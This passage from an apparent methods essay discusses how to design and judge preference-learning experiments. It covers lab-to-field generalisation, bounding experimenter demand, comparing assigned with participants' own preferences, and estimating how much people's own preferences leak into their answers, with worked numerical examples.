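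Smith's questions are useful for judging a preference-learning study. Someone might object that real shopkeepers change their minds, while participants with fixed weights don't. If the learner assumes fixed weights, the objection is to the learner, and researchers can test it by changing the weights during the session. Evidence from repeated surveys that people's answers change also supports the objection. The objection that the van on the screen is only a drawing is weaker until someone shows that a more realistic van would change people's choices.

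Colin Camerer replied to Levitt and List by reviewing studies with both laboratory and field versions. He concluded that there was no replicated evidence that laboratory results fail to carry over to the field when researchers deliberately match the main features of the two settings. In *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, Al-Ubaydli and List respond that strong conclusions require more field experiments that connect the laboratory to the settings of interest.

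The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Camerer limits his conclusion to well-matched studies, and Levitt and List accept that whether results carry over may not matter much when an experiment tests a general theory or develops a method. Comparing two learning algorithms is often an experiment of that kind, but a claim that a robot will satisfy 90 percent of shopkeepers needs evidence from shopkeepers.

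### The wish to please the researcher

Participants may also guess what the researcher hopes to find and try to provide it, which economists call experimenter demand. Studies that assign an objective largely depend on this willingness to cooperate, because a participant who receives a flat fee has no material reason to care about a van's profits. When researchers measure people's own preferences, the same willingness can bias the results. For example, a participant who guesses that the study is about road safety may claim to mind crossings more than she does.

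Even participants who adopt the assigned objective perfectly may work out which robot the researchers built and rate it more generously, which would bias the results. Researchers should make the objective clear to participants but hide which result they hope for.

De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, found a way to estimate how much participants' behaviour is affected by what they think the experimenter wants. They told some participants that they expected them to do more of something than they normally would, and told others that they expected less. In a stronger version, they said that participants would be doing them a favour by doing more, or less. If the unspoken pressure in an ordinary study is weaker than this, the behaviour that people would show without any pressure lies between that of the two groups.

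Across seven online experiments with about 19,000 people and 11 standard tasks, the bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations with the weak messages and 0.6 with the strong ones. In a task that required effort, participants valued pleasing the experimenter as much as a 20 percent increase in their pay for performance.

An open request affects people's answers much more than a hint does. This is encouraging for both kinds of study, because researchers who assign an objective request it openly, while those who measure people's own preferences usually give only hints. It also makes it doubtful that demand explains all of Treiman and colleagues' results, where the differences were 0.36 to 0.7 standard deviations. The comparison is rough, though, because they averaged each person's answers over 12 low offers, which removes some noise and makes a difference look larger.

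A preference-learning study can use the same method. Suppose shopkeepers accept an average of 3.2 extra minutes to avoid a crossing when told that the researchers expect more caution than usual, and 2.8 when told that they expect less. The natural figure then lies between 2.8 and 3.2. If the same messages give 3.9 and 3.5 minutes when people read descriptions instead of looking at maps, switching to descriptions adds between 0.3 minutes (3.5 − 3.2) and 1.1 minutes (3.9 − 2.8), so demand could change the size of the effect but could not have created it.

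The method assumes that participants don't defy the researcher's wishes, and de Quidt and colleagues confirmed this in their own tasks. It also covers only the wishes that the messages mention, so bounds on caution won't show whether participants are trying to seem intelligent.

### Testing assigned and own preferences together

The most direct check is to ask two groups the same questions, one with assigned preferences and one with its own, and train the same learners on each set of answers. The van experiments don't allow this comparison because the researchers taught participants the reward function in every condition. Moore and colleagues used assigned values and participants' own values in separate experiments on a persuasion task, but they were studying persuaders, not preference learners.

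Only the assigned group has a known reward function, so the two groups need a common measure, such as how many held-back choices each learner predicts. With invented figures, the result might look like this:

| Learner | Assigned preferences | Own preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Reads written descriptions | 84% | 71% |
| Observes choices | 80% | 74% |

Both learners do worse with people's own preferences. The drop alone is not very informative, because people may answer less consistently when nobody has told them what to want, which lowers the highest score any learner can reach. The reversed ranking matters more, because a developer who had seen only the first column would have picked the wrong learner for real users.

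If the learners rank in the same order in both groups, the assigned study was a good guide to which learner to choose, even if its scores were too high. Researchers should therefore report how each learner's lead changes between the groups. This requires more people than comparing two learners within one group. Suppose the difference between the two learners' scores has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across people. With 50 people per group, a study has about an 80 percent chance of detecting a 6-point change in the lead. To have the same chance of detecting a 3-point change, it needs about 175 people per group.

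Two more groups can help explain a difference. Researchers can first ask people a few questions about their own preferences, then assign some an objective close to what they already want and others an objective that goes against it. Both groups have the same amount to remember, so if the group with the conflicting objectives does worse, its members' own preferences are probably interfering. Comparing the group with the close objectives to people who follow their own preferences gives an idea of the effect of the assignment itself, including the work of remembering a table and the benefit of having a clear one.

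With numerical objectives, it is even possible to estimate how far people's own preferences leak into their answers. Suppose people act on a mixture of the assigned rate and their own:

$$\text{rate in their answers} = \alpha \times \text{assigned rate} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{own rate}$$

The researchers tell one group that a crossing is worth three minutes and another that it is worth one. The learner estimates 2.8 minutes from the first group's answers and 1.2 from the second's. The assigned rates differ by 2 minutes and the estimates by 1.6, so α is 0.8. The formula then gives two minutes as the participants' own rate, since 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.8. This works only if the two groups have similar preferences on average and the learner recovers rates correctly from error-free answers. Researchers can check the second condition by using a program to generate the answers.

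An evaluation needs some objectives that match people's inclinations and some that oppose them. If every objective matches, participants who ignored the instructions appear to have followed them, and a learner with good background knowledge can guess the objective. Opposing objectives expose both problems, but they can also provoke the resistance that Treiman and colleagues found. It is reasonable to ask people to reverse how they value a detour, but asking them to reward a robot for hitting pedestrians would mostly measure their reluctance.

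Learning an objective may change what people want afterwards, which is a problem if each person goes through both conditions to save money. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught* describes an experiment that tests for this effect. Participants respond to unfair offers in the ultimatum game, learn another person's preferences, and then respond to offers again, to show whether the other person's attitude to fairness has influenced their own. If researchers have to use the same people twice, they should measure people's own preferences first. A separate group that answers from its own preferences both times would show how much of any improvement comes from practice.
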